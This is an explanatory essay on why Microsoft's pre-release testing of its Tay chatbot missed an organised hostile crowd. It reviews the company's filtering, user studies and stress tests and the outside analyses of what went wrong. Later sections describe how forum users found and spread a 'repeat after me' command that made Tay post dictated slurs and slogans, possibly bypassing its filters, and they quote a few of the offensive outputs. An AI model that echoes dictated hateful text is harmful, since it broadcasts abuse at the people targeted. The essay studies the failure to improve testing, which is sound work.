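# Why Microsoft's Pre-release Testing of Tay Missed an Organised Hostile Crowd

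## What was Tay, and what happened when it was released?

Tay was a chatbot, a program that carries on written conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. By then users had got it to post racist, antisemitic and sexist messages from a verified account. People soon cited the episode as a warning about machine learning, though they drew different lessons from it. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, observed that the press had written mostly about the people who talked to Tay and much less about its designers. The designers' part is harder to explain, because they had tested the bot before release and were comfortable with how it behaved.

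### The bot and its stated purpose

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the team behind the Bing search engine. Microsoft said on the bot's official website, quoted in Snopes (2016), that Tay was for research on "conversational understanding" and would entertain people with casual and playful talk. The company stressed the entertainment when speaking to reporters. Kati London, the researcher who led Tay's development, told BuzzFeed News that it was "really designed to be entertainment". A spokeswoman also described it as entertainment to CNNMoney (2016), and said that whatever the bot learned would "inform future products".

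Microsoft aimed Tay at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States because they were the country's dominant users of mobile chat services, according to Tay's About page, which is quoted in part in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. Microsoft gave the bot the manner of a 19-year-old American girl, with slang, emoji and opinions. Its Twitter profile included the phrase "zero chill", which Scherer glossed as being particularly reckless. London told BuzzFeed News that Tay "definitely has positions on things". When a bot's appeal is its irreverence, it is harder to tell a cheeky answer from a fault. Before the launch, a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Tay whether it would kill the infant Hitler, and was delighted when it answered "Of course".

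People could talk to Tay on Twitter, on the messaging app Kik and on GroupMe, Microsoft's own group-chat app. Microsoft also opened profiles for it on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Twitter matters most here because anyone could write to the bot there, and its replies were public.

Microsoft gave no detail of the AI techniques behind Tay, according to Vanian (2016) in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*. The company said its main source was public data, which it had anonymised and then "modeled, cleaned and filtered". It said it also used material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians, whom it declined to name. A machine-learning program extracts patterns from such text, including which words tend to appear together and what sort of reply tends to follow what sort of remark. These patterns let it produce a plausible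 answer without knowing what the answer is about. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) notes that Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and draw associations from it, but had none of what people know about the event or the politics of discussing it.

New America also complains that "public data" is so general a description that outsiders could not check the material for bias. The complaint is fair, and it also weakens claims that some of Microsoft's critics made about the data. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) stated as fact, without offering evidence, that Tay had trained on "a bunch of nasty tweets". Microsoft's account is too vague to confirm this or rule it out.

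Before Tay, Microsoft already ran a chatbot called XiaoIce in China. Microsoft reported in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology it published two days after Tay's launch, that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce. That success led the company to wonder whether a similar bot would captivate people in a very different culture, so it launched Tay as an experiment to find out.

### The promise that Tay would get smarter

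Microsoft promoted the bot by saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but it never quite explained which of several possible meanings it intended.

Tay would use details such as a person's nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status to tailor its replies. London said that with more conversation, the bot would speak to a person in a way that was "more appropriate and more relevant".

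But the slogan also suggests *online learning*, in which a system changes its behaviour in response to users' input while it is in use. If a bot learns online, a phrase that one person types in the morning can appear in its reply to someone else that afternoon, without an engineer reviewing it. Unlike a system that learns only before release, the bot keeps changing after its makers last inspect it, and anyone who talks to it can change it.

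Scherer and most other observers thought Tay absorbed the language of the tweets people sent it, and they were probably at least partly right. The day after the launch, Microsoft said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". But nobody outside the company had a technical description of how Tay learned. London called the method "part of the special sauce" and would not explain it. Microsoft also told CNNMoney that it would store conversations, scrubbed of personal data, for up to a year, so it may have expected engineers to make some of the improvements later, using those records. How much Tay learned in its 16 hours is therefore less clear than the slogan implied.

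### The vocabulary of testing

A few terms recur whenever people argue about what Microsoft should have done.

*Quality assurance*, or QA, is the checking meant to find and remove defects before a company releases its software. For a chatbot, this could mean confirming that it answers every message and does not crash when sent an emoji. In a *user study*, recruited people use a product while its makers record how they behave and what they think of it. A *stress test* puts the system under demanding conditions that the makers choose, such as many messages at once or messages full of misspellings.

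In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A participant in a user study might ask Tay about music and then say whether the answer was funny, while a red-teamer would try to make it praise Hitler. Microsoft said in its apology that it had run user studies and stress tests on Tay, but did not say whether anybody had red-teamed it.

Who uses a system also matters. A *cooperative user* uses it roughly as its makers intend. Most people who sign up for user studies are cooperative in this sense, however much they differ in age or background. A *hostile crowd* is many users who want a system to misbehave and share what they find, with or without a leader.

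### The sixteen hours

A BuzzFeed News reporter had a week with Tay before it opened to the public, and the resulting article is a useful outside account of how the bot behaved with friendly users. The reporter found it entertaining, manic and often nonsensical. Asked what people should know about it, Tay replied "true and not true". It won a round of Two Truths and a Lie by guessing correctly that the reporter was not in a band. It coped reasonably well with one person at a time, but in groups it lost track of who was speaking to whom. The reporter's 18-year-old brother, who was in the target audience, said goodnight to it and got "I love you" in return. Tay's faults were those of a clumsy product, and the article treats them as faults that more conversation might fix.

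On Wednesday 23 March Tay posted its first tweet, a greeting to the world with a globe emoji in place of the "o" in "world". Its early exchanges were much like those BuzzFeed News had described. CNNMoney's reporter found some replies a little creepy because they sounded so much like a sarcastic teenager, though the long answers sent within a second showed that Tay was a bot. It could tell her the time in Australia, but a quick run of random questions confused it. When somebody asked who had created it, Tay named a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab, "what u would call my parents". Vanian, who covered the bot as a light novelty on launch day, also reported a tweet in which it showed a fondness for marijuana.

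Tay began posting offensive messages the same day. Over the following hours it voiced support for genocide, repeated conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and insulted the game developer Zoe Quinn, already a frequent target of online harassment. It answered "It was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust had happened. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

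The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), drawing on its reporter's search of the bot's timeline, found that Tay had copied many of the worst posts from users who typed "repeat after me". Tay made the remark about Gervais without that prompt, in the middle of an unremarkable conversation. It also gave ugly replies to users who weren't hostile. When MIT Technology Review's reporter doubted in a tweet that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, Tay replied with an obscene line about the singer Taylor Swift.

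Tay's posts were ideologically inconsistent. The Verge noted that within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also announced "i love feminism now". This is roughly what one would expect of a program that echoes and recombines what different people say to it.

Just after midnight on 24 March, Tay signed off with a tweet that humans needed sleep after "so many conversations today". Hernandez (2016) reported in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* that the bot's homepage now had a banner about "going offline for a while to absorb it all". In the roughly 16 hours since its first message, Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets and its following had grown past 50,000. It averaged around 100 tweets a minute, too many for a person to read each one before it went out. The 96,000 figure includes everything Tay posted on Twitter, even harmless chatter, so it doesn't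 show what share was offensive.

The clean-up seems to have come after the shutdown. The Verge reported on the morning of 24 March that Microsoft had started deleting the worst tweets. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* said the vast majority of the bot's tweets appeared to be gone, but Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* reported that many of the bad ones were still up. Screenshots kept circulating and now make up much of the public record. This makes the case harder to study, because people take screenshots of what shocks them and seldom of the message that came before it.

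### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft's account of the failure changed over two days. In one statement on Thursday 24 March, the company presented the trouble as a by-product of learning, with responses "indicative of the types of interactions" some people were having with the bot. In another, which Hernandez quoted the same day, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published the apology, in which he described a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability. Lee took full responsibility on the company's behalf for not foreseeing this possibility, but he did not say what the vulnerability was. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, traced many of the users to the message boards 4chan and 8chan.

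Lee promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. But almost a week after the launch, according to Snopes, Microsoft accidentally switched the bot back on while working on its programming, and Tay spammed hundreds of followers. By 31 March the account was closed to public view.

Tay had prepared answers for some sensitive subjects, so somebody at Microsoft had thought about topics on which a joking teenage persona would be a disaster. New America's example is the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. Some reporters nevertheless concluded that Microsoft had taken no precautions. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote that the company had apparently put no automatic filter on racist labels or common expletives, and Business Insider thought this was clear from the tweets. They may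 still have been right about the filter, because a safe reply about Garner would not stop a slur in another conversation.

Tay's failure needs more explanation than an untested bot's would. Microsoft had already run a chatbot for millions of people in China, and it said that it had filtered Tay, studied it with diverse groups of users and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. Lee wrote that the company invited a broader public only "once we got comfortable with how Tay was interacting with users". That comfort lasted less than a day, though it was presumably sincere, since few companies would knowingly release a bot that would behave as Tay did.

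## What testing did Microsoft say it had done?

Almost everything on record about Tay's testing comes from a few sentences in Microsoft's apology of 25 March 2016. Peter Lee wrote that during development the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups", and stress-tested the bot "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". He added that Microsoft had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

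Lee wrote his apology for the general public, so it lacks the detail of a test report. But he was fairly specific about what the tests were for, and each kind of work he listed is good at finding some faults but poor at finding others.

### A lot of filtering

Lee may have used "filtering" to mean removing offensive material from Tay's public data before the program learned from it, or checking live conversations for what users wrote or what the bot was about to post. Cleaning the training text makes a bot less likely to produce a slur unprompted, but it doesn't address slurs that users supply after launch.

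Tay did have some live filtering, including its prepared answer about Eric Garner. Observers also saw a fixed reply on Gamergate, the online harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry that began in 2014. This is a simple form of *blocklist*, a list of words or topics that a bot refuses to use or answers with a fixed reply. The choice of Gamergate suggests that someone on the team had online harassment in mind, at least as a subject that users might bring up. Tay still insulted Zoe Quinn, one of the campaign's main targets. A fixed reply that depends on the word "Gamergate" isn't triggered when a user types only her name.

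*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018), a paper on why chatbots handle the subject of race so badly, gives the best account of what blocklists can do. (O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research.) In the basic design, a program compares each draft message with a dictionary of forbidden strings of letters and discards the draft if any part matches. Other designs check the user's message instead and answer with a warning, or match patterns rather than exact strings. The method is crude and needs few resources, and people who made Twitter bots regarded it as the default protection. According to the paper, these developers reacted with "profound disbelief" when Microsoft appeared not to have used a blocklist against hate speech.

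The word "appeared" is needed because Microsoft has not said what was on its list. Tay did post racial slurs, so the list may have covered topics but not slurs, or some kinds of message may have bypassed it. An outsider can't tell which from the tweets.

An ordinary blocklist could have stopped some of Tay's offensive messages, but not all of them. Tay's remark about Ricky Gervais contained the name "hitler", so a filter on outgoing messages could have blocked it. Tay's answer about the Holocaust, "It was made up", contains only harmless words, so a filter would have had to check the question as well. *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016) quoted, as a relatively mild example, a widely copied tweet that called the American president a monkey. The tweet also named Hitler, so a filter might have caught it by luck, but a user who left Hitler out would have got the insult through.

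Pictures are even harder to filter than words. Users could send Tay photos and it would write on them, so Lee apologised for its images as well as its words. Schlesinger and colleagues mention that Tay scrawled "swag", which no list of forbidden words would include, on pictures of Hitler's face.

A longer blocklist catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless words. Schlesinger and colleagues quote the creator of *wordfilter*, a public blocklist for Twitter bots, who was willing to lose words such as "homogenous" and "Pakistan" because they contain slurs. They object that this excludes an entire country and its diaspora from the conversation. They also argue that deleting particular strings of letters is at best a partial remedy, because racism doesn't depend on them. Microsoft faced the same trade-off with Zo, the chatbot that followed Tay. According to Gizmodo Australia, which found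 Zo boring, Microsoft programmed it to avoid politics, race and religion. A very cautious list would have defeated the purpose of Tay, whose whole appeal was having "zero chill".

Still, the bot makers were right that a decent blocklist on outgoing messages would have removed many of the worst tweets with little effort, and Microsoft was at fault for having none, or only a thin one. But a blocklist contains only what its makers have thought of, and they find out whether it works by trying to get round it. Lee described how much filtering Microsoft had built but didn't mention anyone trying to defeat it.

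### User studies and stress tests

The makers of a bot like Tay can learn from a user study whether a 20-year-old finds the jokes funny, whether the slang is already out of date and whether people come back the next day. Recruiting diverse groups helps them find problems that a handful of engineers trying out the bot among themselves would probably miss. For example, the bot may misread some dialects, or people of another background may dislike a joke that amused the writers. Such a study can also turn up a little hostility, since some participants will swear at a chatbot out of curiosity.

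Lee didn't say how the groups were diverse. Companies usually mean age, sex, ethnicity or where people live, and a group can vary widely in all of these without including anyone who wants to see Tay praise Hitler. Even if such a person had taken part, he would have been talking to the bot while its makers took notes.

A stress test could cover hostile use, because the makers choose the conditions. They also choose what counts as failure. If the aim is a positive experience, failures are things that spoil a conversation, such as slow answers, repetition, losing track of the topic, or perhaps insulting the user. The reporter who had Tay for a week ran into a few of these faults.

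A user who asks Tay for a slur and gets one has had a good experience, and a company that counts messages per session or return visits might take him for one of the bot's keenest fans. The people harmed are those who read the post on Twitter, or the woman it is about, and none of them is taking part in the conversation. A test that scores only the experience of the person chatting will therefore miss the harm, however many conditions the testers try.

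On a more generous reading, Lee was using the soft language common in such apologies, and "positive experience" may refer to tests in which staff swore at Tay to check that it stayed polite. That would fit his claim that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse. Its engineers may have found several ways to provoke the bot and blocked each of them.

If Microsoft had asked testers to attack Tay deliberately, it would have helped the company to say so, but Lee wrote only of preparation. A team can prepare for abuse by writing fixed replies, without asking anyone to attack the chatbot. Lee's silence is weak evidence that no such testing took place, since he left out almost everything else as well. I suspect Microsoft did little testing of this kind, if any.

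Microsoft also based its decision to open Tay to the public on being comfortable with how the bot behaved with its users so far, but the move to Twitter changed who those users were. Lee called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. He mentioned no intermediate step, such as a trial with a few thousand strangers and a cap on how much the bot could post.

Lee also expected the bot to improve through more interaction with users, so for Microsoft the release was partly a continuation of development. He argued that a company can't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and must often do that learning in public. He was right that a laboratory can't fully reproduce Twitter. But if the launch was an experiment, it needed someone to monitor it and a rule for when to stop, and he described neither.

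### XiaoIce as evidence

XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, gave the company another reason for confidence. It had been running for about 18 months, on a much larger scale than any user study. Bass reported that its conversations averaged about 23 exchanges per session, longer than most people would ever spend talking to Siri. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites an earlier *New York Times* report that people turned to XiaoIce after a heartbreak or the loss of a job, and often told it "I love you".

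This is good evidence that people enjoy talking to such a bot. It also looks like evidence of safety, because XiaoIce had 40 million users and no scandal on the scale of Tay's. Even if only one user in a million had wanted to make XiaoIce say something vile, that would have been 40 people.

XiaoIce's clean record depended on its surroundings as well as on the bot itself. Vanian pointed out that it had learned its language from people on a heavily censored web, where local watchdogs would probably have shut down anyone feeding it offensive talk. Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, whom Santa Clara University quotes, similarly suggested that users in China hold back because they may lose their accounts, and that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the messages would disappear anyway. XiaoIce might have been as easy to corrupt as Tay, but Microsoft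 had little chance of finding out on a network where other people removed both the attackers and the results.

Nobody has shown that censorship made the difference. Bright offered it as an intuition, and Vanian noted that the language XiaoIce encountered was inoffensive "at least to China's authorities", who don't necessarily object to the same things as an American newspaper. A censor who deletes mentions of Tiananmen might still allow plenty of sexism. XiaoIce may also have had better filters after 18 months of use, or users who mostly wanted a sympathetic listener. It hardly matters which explanation is right when judging Microsoft's decision, because each describes something XiaoIce had and Tay would lack.

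It isn't even clear how far the two bots were the same program. Lee wrote of trying "an AI like this" in the United States. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further in *Tools and Weapons*, his 2019 book with Carol Ann Browne. In a passage that Gadgets 360 quotes, he described the launch as bringing XiaoIce to America under a new name. If he meant this literally, XiaoIce's record was decent evidence that the software could handle heavy use. It would still have been weak evidence that the filters would work, because a list of dangerous Chinese words and topics has to be rebuilt from scratch for American English.

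Microsoft knew it was moving the bot to a very different place, but it set out to learn only whether people there would like it. Motherboard observed that XiaoIce had never met the kind of abuse that plagued Tay, and Microsoft seems to have mistaken this luck for a quality of the bot.

### What Lee left out

An engineer from another company who wanted to judge Microsoft's tests would need several facts that Lee didn't give:

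- How many people tested Tay, and how Microsoft found them. Friends of the staff behave differently from strangers.
- How long the tests ran. Some faults appear only after days of use.
- What Microsoft asked the testers to do, and whether they followed a script or chatted as they pleased.
- Whether anyone played the part of an attacker, alone or in a group.
- Whether Tay was learning from its users at the time. If the engineers had switched learning off, the testers met a different system from the one that Microsoft put on Twitter.
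- Who had the authority to stop the bot after launch, and what would have made them use it.

These gaps are not necessarily omissions in the testing. Bass wrote that Microsoft "simply didn't prepare for the usual Internet trolls", which contradicts Lee's claim to have prepared for many types of abuse. Her only evidence was what had happened to the bot, and the fixed replies are evidence of at least some preparation.

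The outcome shows only that whatever tests Microsoft ran did not lead it to close the weakness that users exploited. Perhaps nobody tried that method, or somebody tried a version of it that the filters happened to stop, or a tester reported the problem and the team judged it too minor to delay the launch. The remedy would differ in each case, since hiring more testers does not help a company that ignores their reports. Lee took responsibility for "not seeing this possibility ahead of time", and if he meant it literally, nobody had reported the problem.

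Microsoft may have run hostile tests that it did not disclose, but that possibility does not justify crediting it with them.

The gaps may partly reflect how Microsoft worked at the time. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* reports that Microsoft had few internal processes for governing AI development before the Tay episode. It set up an ethics committee, Aether, in 2017 and, in 2018, an office with the power to enforce its policies. If ITPro is right, Tay's team may not have been required in March 2016 to show its test results to anyone outside the project, or to write them up in a form the company could later publish.

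### Tay's accidental return

Outsiders saw Tay's testing in progress once, when Microsoft accidentally switched the bot back on early on Wednesday 30 March. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described it as stuck in a loop, talking to itself and several other accounts. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Tay also posted that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police.

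The Independent's *TayTweets* quoted Microsoft's explanation that "as part of testing, she was inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period". The message Tay repeated reads like a fixed reply to people who write too quickly. If so, Tay may have triggered it by answering its own posts, with each copy triggering another. Microsoft didn't confirm this.

Ordinary quality assurance should find a loop like this, which could occur without a hostile crowd. But the engineers were in the middle of changing the program, so the fault may have been new, which makes it poor evidence about the checks Microsoft ran before launch. The accidental activation reveals more about Microsoft's testing, because it shows that the engineers' test that morning could reach the public account, which now had about four times as many followers as on its first day. The usual precaution is to test on a private account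 with no connection to the live one.

### What Microsoft's executives said later

Several senior people at Microsoft have said a good deal since the apology about Tay's effect on the company, but the statements below don't fill in any of the gaps Lee left.

Bass interviewed Lili Cheng, who ran the research lab that developed Tay, before and after the release. Beforehand, Cheng said, "I know we will get it wrong. Tay is going to offend somebody." She expected some offence and was willing to go ahead, which makes it less plausible that Microsoft simply believed Tay to be harmless. But she was probably thinking of a joke that misfired with one user, a risk a company might reasonably accept, rather than a night of Nazi slogans.

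Afterwards Cheng told Bass that her team had been "probably overfocused" on technical challenges when much of the problem was social. This is the only later remark about what the team had focused on before launch. It is consistent with the team testing whether the bot worked and thinking less about what people would do with it, but it doesn't describe any actual test. In a later interview, quoted in Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*, she said the lesson was that "more thought needs to be given to the humans who use them".

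Satya Nadella, the chief executive, spoke about Tay at Microsoft's Build conference for software developers on 30 March, the day of the accidental return. He said that a bot should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful, and that "Tay was not up to these marks", according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. Fortune (2016) quoted the phrase as "not up to the market", which is probably a mishearing. Nadella also said that Microsoft was going back to the drawing board. Bass reported that he didn't really use Tay and called himself "petrified to even ask it anything".

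By 2017 Nadella was describing the episode as a security problem. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said that the company first needed to be able to "foresee these attacks" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*, ITPro). He then asked "how can we test it" and said that Microsoft was working on this. A year and a half after Tay, Microsoft's chief executive was still describing the testing of AI systems as unfinished work, which fits poorly with the confident list of tests in Lee's apology.

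The passages that Gizmodo Australia and Gadgets 360 quote from Smith and Browne's book don't mention any tests, although the book appeared three years later and Smith was in a position to know what testing had been done. They cover XiaoIce's popularity, a complaint from the singer Taylor Swift's lawyers over the name "Tay", and the need for "stronger AI safeguards".

Anderson (2019), in *Microsoft was almost sued by Taylor Swift for its controversial “Tay” chatbot*, a press report of the book, opens by saying that Microsoft brought XiaoIce to the United States "after months of testing and tweaking". The words are Anderson's own, with no quotation marks or attribution to the book, though a reader could easily take them for something Smith had revealed. His short news item is also loose about other details, such as Tay's time online, which he gives as 18 hours rather than about 16. Months of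 testing would be quite normal for a product like this and may well have happened, but Anderson's sentence is not evidence for it and doesn't describe what the testers did.

In 2023, when Microsoft was adding a new AI chatbot to its Bing search engine, chief technology officer Kevin Scott said in a podcast interview that Tay was "one of the catalyzing events" behind the company's work on responsible AI (reported in Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). He was explaining why Microsoft had felt ready to move fast with the new Bing, so he had some interest in presenting Tay as a lesson well learned.

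Sarah Bird, who led engineering for Microsoft's responsible AI work, called Tay "a very important learning experience" in CTech's *Bird’s eye view*. She was more open about the new Bing than anyone had been about Tay. Her team had worked on the technology for a long time, she said, "but it was not fully tested until it reached the users". After the launch, they reviewed failures that people had shared, looked for patterns and adjusted the system every day. This is close to Lee's view that some misuse comes to light only in public, but Bird's team expected to make repairs from the first day and had people assigned to make them.

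## What did the hostile users do, and what weakness did they use?

Microsoft never named the vulnerability that Lee mentioned in his apology, so outsiders had to work it out from Tay's tweets and from the message boards where people had discussed the bot. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, did one of the more careful analyses and published it within days on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He concluded that users had found a command that made Tay post whatever they typed. Many journalists, and later some security researchers, instead wrote that Tay had learned offensive language from the people who talked to it. The difference matters because a company would test for these two weaknesses in quite different ways.

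### An afternoon on /pol/

Thomas took his timeline from 4chan, a site where anyone can post pictures and messages without an account. At 11:00 on Wednesday 23 March, somebody on its "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/) started a thread called "Tay - New AI from Microsoft". Users of the board then spent almost six hours provoking the bot. Thomas thought they were trolling it "essentially at random", and he saw no evidence that they knew how it worked. They found many of its replies funny, but Thomas thought they did Tay no lasting damage.

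At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that if someone told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post that person's next words as its own. The crowd had taken almost six hours to find this *echo command*, which Microsoft had not told the public about. At 16:55, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example to prove that the method worked.

Thomas doesn't give a time zone for his times. The intervals between them are unaffected, but it is unclear how long people could use the published instructions before Tay signed off at midnight. They had about seven hours if his times and the sign-off are in the same time zone, but only about four if his times are Pacific and the sign-off was Eastern.

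Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, describes a typical exchange in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). The user gave the command, Tay promised to do its best, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last message, so that Tay seemed to have come up with it unprompted. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) recounts a case in which a user got Tay to repeat the "fourteen words", a white supremacist slogan that neo-Nazis use as a pledge.

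The people involved played different parts, mostly without having agreed to. Many probed the bot, one of them discovered the command, and one person published it. Far more people could then copy the method in seconds, without any skill. Others passed the screenshots around, and not all of them were hostile. Zoe Quinn tweeted a picture of Tay's insult to her, commenting that it had taken "them" only hours to ruin the bot for her. Neff and Nagy also cite a press report that users of 4chan and 8chan exchanged screenshots of their private conversations with Tay, which gave other users ideas about what to try next.

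Microsoft started to block users who were abusing Tay, according to an Inverse report archived in the AI Incident Database. Blocking can work against a few persistent people, but it is much less effective once a method of abuse is public, because anyone who has read the instructions can take a blocked user's place.

### Text that users dictated

Thomas thought that a programmer had written the echo command as a rule, and that Tay had not learned it from conversation. A program that learns to chat from examples produces a likely reply to each message, so there is no particular reason to expect it to follow an order exactly. Tay certainly had other hand-written rules, such as its fixed reply about Gamergate. Thomas guessed that engineers had added the echo early in development, when nobody else was talking to the bot, so that they could feed it a sentence and see what it did next, and had then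 forgotten to remove it.

In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas suggested where the rule might have come from. AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language) is a notation for scripted chatbots in which a developer pairs a pattern, such as a greeting, with a template for the answer. When a user's message matches the pattern, the bot sends the template, sometimes with the user's own words inserted. A free chatbot called ALICE came with a library of these rules, which other people copied and altered. Thomas found an altered copy online with rules for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Microsoft had built Tay's scripted behaviour on ALICE's library, or a similar one, and had failed to remove a dangerous rule.

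Thomas's evidence doesn't support the title of his post. In the copy he found, "repeat after me" produced a complaint about playing word games, and the basic public version of ALICE replied to the same phrase with only three dots. ALICE did repeat the user's words when he tried "repeat this". Since neither version repeated the user's words when given the phrase that worked on Tay, Microsoft would have had to use another version or write the rule itself. Thomas did show that rules for repeating a user's words were familiar in scripted chatbots long before Tay.

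The team may also have included the repeat command on purpose. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes and played games, and repeating what somebody says is an old game. Nobody has confirmed that the command was deliberate, but whether it was affects what kind of check would have caught the problem. An engineer who compared Tay with a list of its intended features would have noticed a forgotten rule, but would have marked the command as working if it was on the list.

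An echo rule might also explain how slurs got past Tay's filters. Thomas believed that some of Tay's rules overrode or bypassed the part of the program that composed its replies. If Microsoft's filter checked only composed replies, it would have missed the echoed text. This is conjecture, but it would explain how Tay could post tweets that even the simplest list of forbidden words would have stopped, when Microsoft said it had built a lot of filtering.

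Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that users had "almost always" dictated the objectionable ones through the echo command. He was right to insist on reading the whole thread, since a screenshot can leave out the command. But he published only a small sample, which he called non-random, and gave no count that anyone could check.

Ottenheimer also overstated how far others agreed with him. He quoted The Verge as having reached the same conclusion, but left out the next sentence, where it reported that some of Tay's weirder remarks had come unprompted. He wrote that Thomas had "proved the analysis true", although Thomas had warned readers that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and might be wrong. Ottenheimer's account of the worst tweets is still probably correct. The Verge found the same pattern in its own search, and the published instructions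 explain why so many people began using the same phrase.

Users could play a similar trick with pictures. The machine-learning researcher who writes as Smerity pointed out in *TayAndYou* that Tay had only a small number of remarks about faces in photos. Anyone could send it a picture of Hitler and get a flattering caption, without Tay having learned anything from users.

### Text from before the launch

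Some of Tay's offensive posts came without the echo command. Thomas doubted this when he read it in Business Insider, because the site seemed to be using pictures that trolls had posted rather than complete threads. He then found an example in Google's stored copy of a Twitter conversation, where Tay replied that Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

Thomas thought Tay had assembled this sentence from patterns in a large body of text. Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism appear together in a good deal of writing, and Tay had put all three into a sentence about a comedian. If the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Thomas suggested, Tay might have answered that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. That would have been the same mistake, but few people would have taken a screenshot of it. Tay could have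 picked up these associations from almost any large collection of English, without anyone teaching it on launch day.

Smerity went much further and argued that Tay was "toxic" before its release. He showed that one of its wittier replies duplicated a message from a month earlier, and claimed that most of the replies that got attention were almost exact repeats of older text. Such a match is good evidence that a single reply came from Microsoft's data, because a user is less likely to have happened to quote a month-old line that day. But Smerity's example was a joke. He extended the claim to many of Tay's worst tweets without showing matches for them, and it can't be true of any that users dictated.

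The insult that Tay sent to MIT Technology Review is harder to trace. The reporter had earlier asked whether Tay preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, but hadn't asked for anything obscene or dictated the words. The insult may have come from Microsoft's data, as the magazine assumed, or equally from something another user had typed that day.

### Text that Tay may have learned

Most people remember the explanation that Twitter taught Tay to be racist. eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016) reported that the bot began by "parroting" users and ended by generating hateful remarks of its own. Another article in the AI Incident Database gives the same sequence. Walker's *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (2016) described the echo command but added that Tay also drew on racist messages when it answered other people. Walker inferred this from a developer's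 remark that Tay would get smarter with conversation. Microsoft's first statement, quoted by Snopes, had also encouraged the idea that Tay learned from users.

Tay could have learned this quickly if it worked as Neff and Nagy describe. In their account, XiaoIce and Tay stored conversations, searched them for situations like the current one and ranked the possible answers. Once its makers add the day's conversations to the store, such a bot can repeat one user's sentence to another without being retrained. Dennis Mortensen, the founder of a company that made a scheduling assistant, thought it likely that Tay did this, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But he was reasoning from Microsoft's earlier work on XiaoIce, and Neff and Nagy say their article doesn't set out to explain how Tay worked inside.

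Thomas's original post said that text Tay repeated on command entered its language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it, so that every hostile conversation made the next one worse. He later looked for examples and found none. In an update, he withdrew the claim and wrote that Tay seemed to repeat such text only straight after the command. His timeline also counts against rapid learning, because by his account /pol/ users had been abusing Tay for almost six hours with little effect. Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning at all.

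To show that Tay had learned an offensive phrase, somebody would need to find one that a user typed after the launch, that was absent from Microsoft's original data, and that Tay later used unprompted with someone else. These writers offer no such evidence. Even if Tay did learn this way, people outside Microsoft would struggle to prove it because they can't search the original data. Thomas accepted that persistent trolling can corrupt a chatbot, and doubted only that it was the main cause of Tay's worst posts.

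Most likely, users dictated the majority of the worst tweets, and Tay put together a smaller number from the text Microsoft had given it. Tay may also have picked up some phrases during the day, but the evidence for this is mainly Microsoft's description of the bot.

### The damaged record

These proportions can't be checked because Microsoft deleted hateful posts from its own account. It had good reason to do so, but the deletions broke up the conversations that would have shown where each post came from. Thomas could read the Gervais exchange only because Google had kept a copy.

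The surviving screenshots exaggerate how much Tay came up with by itself, since trolls had good reason to crop out their own instructions. A search of public threads may understate it, because people also talked to Tay on Kik, on GroupMe and in Twitter direct messages. Ottenheimer posted a small sample that included some direct messages, but most of these private conversations never became public.

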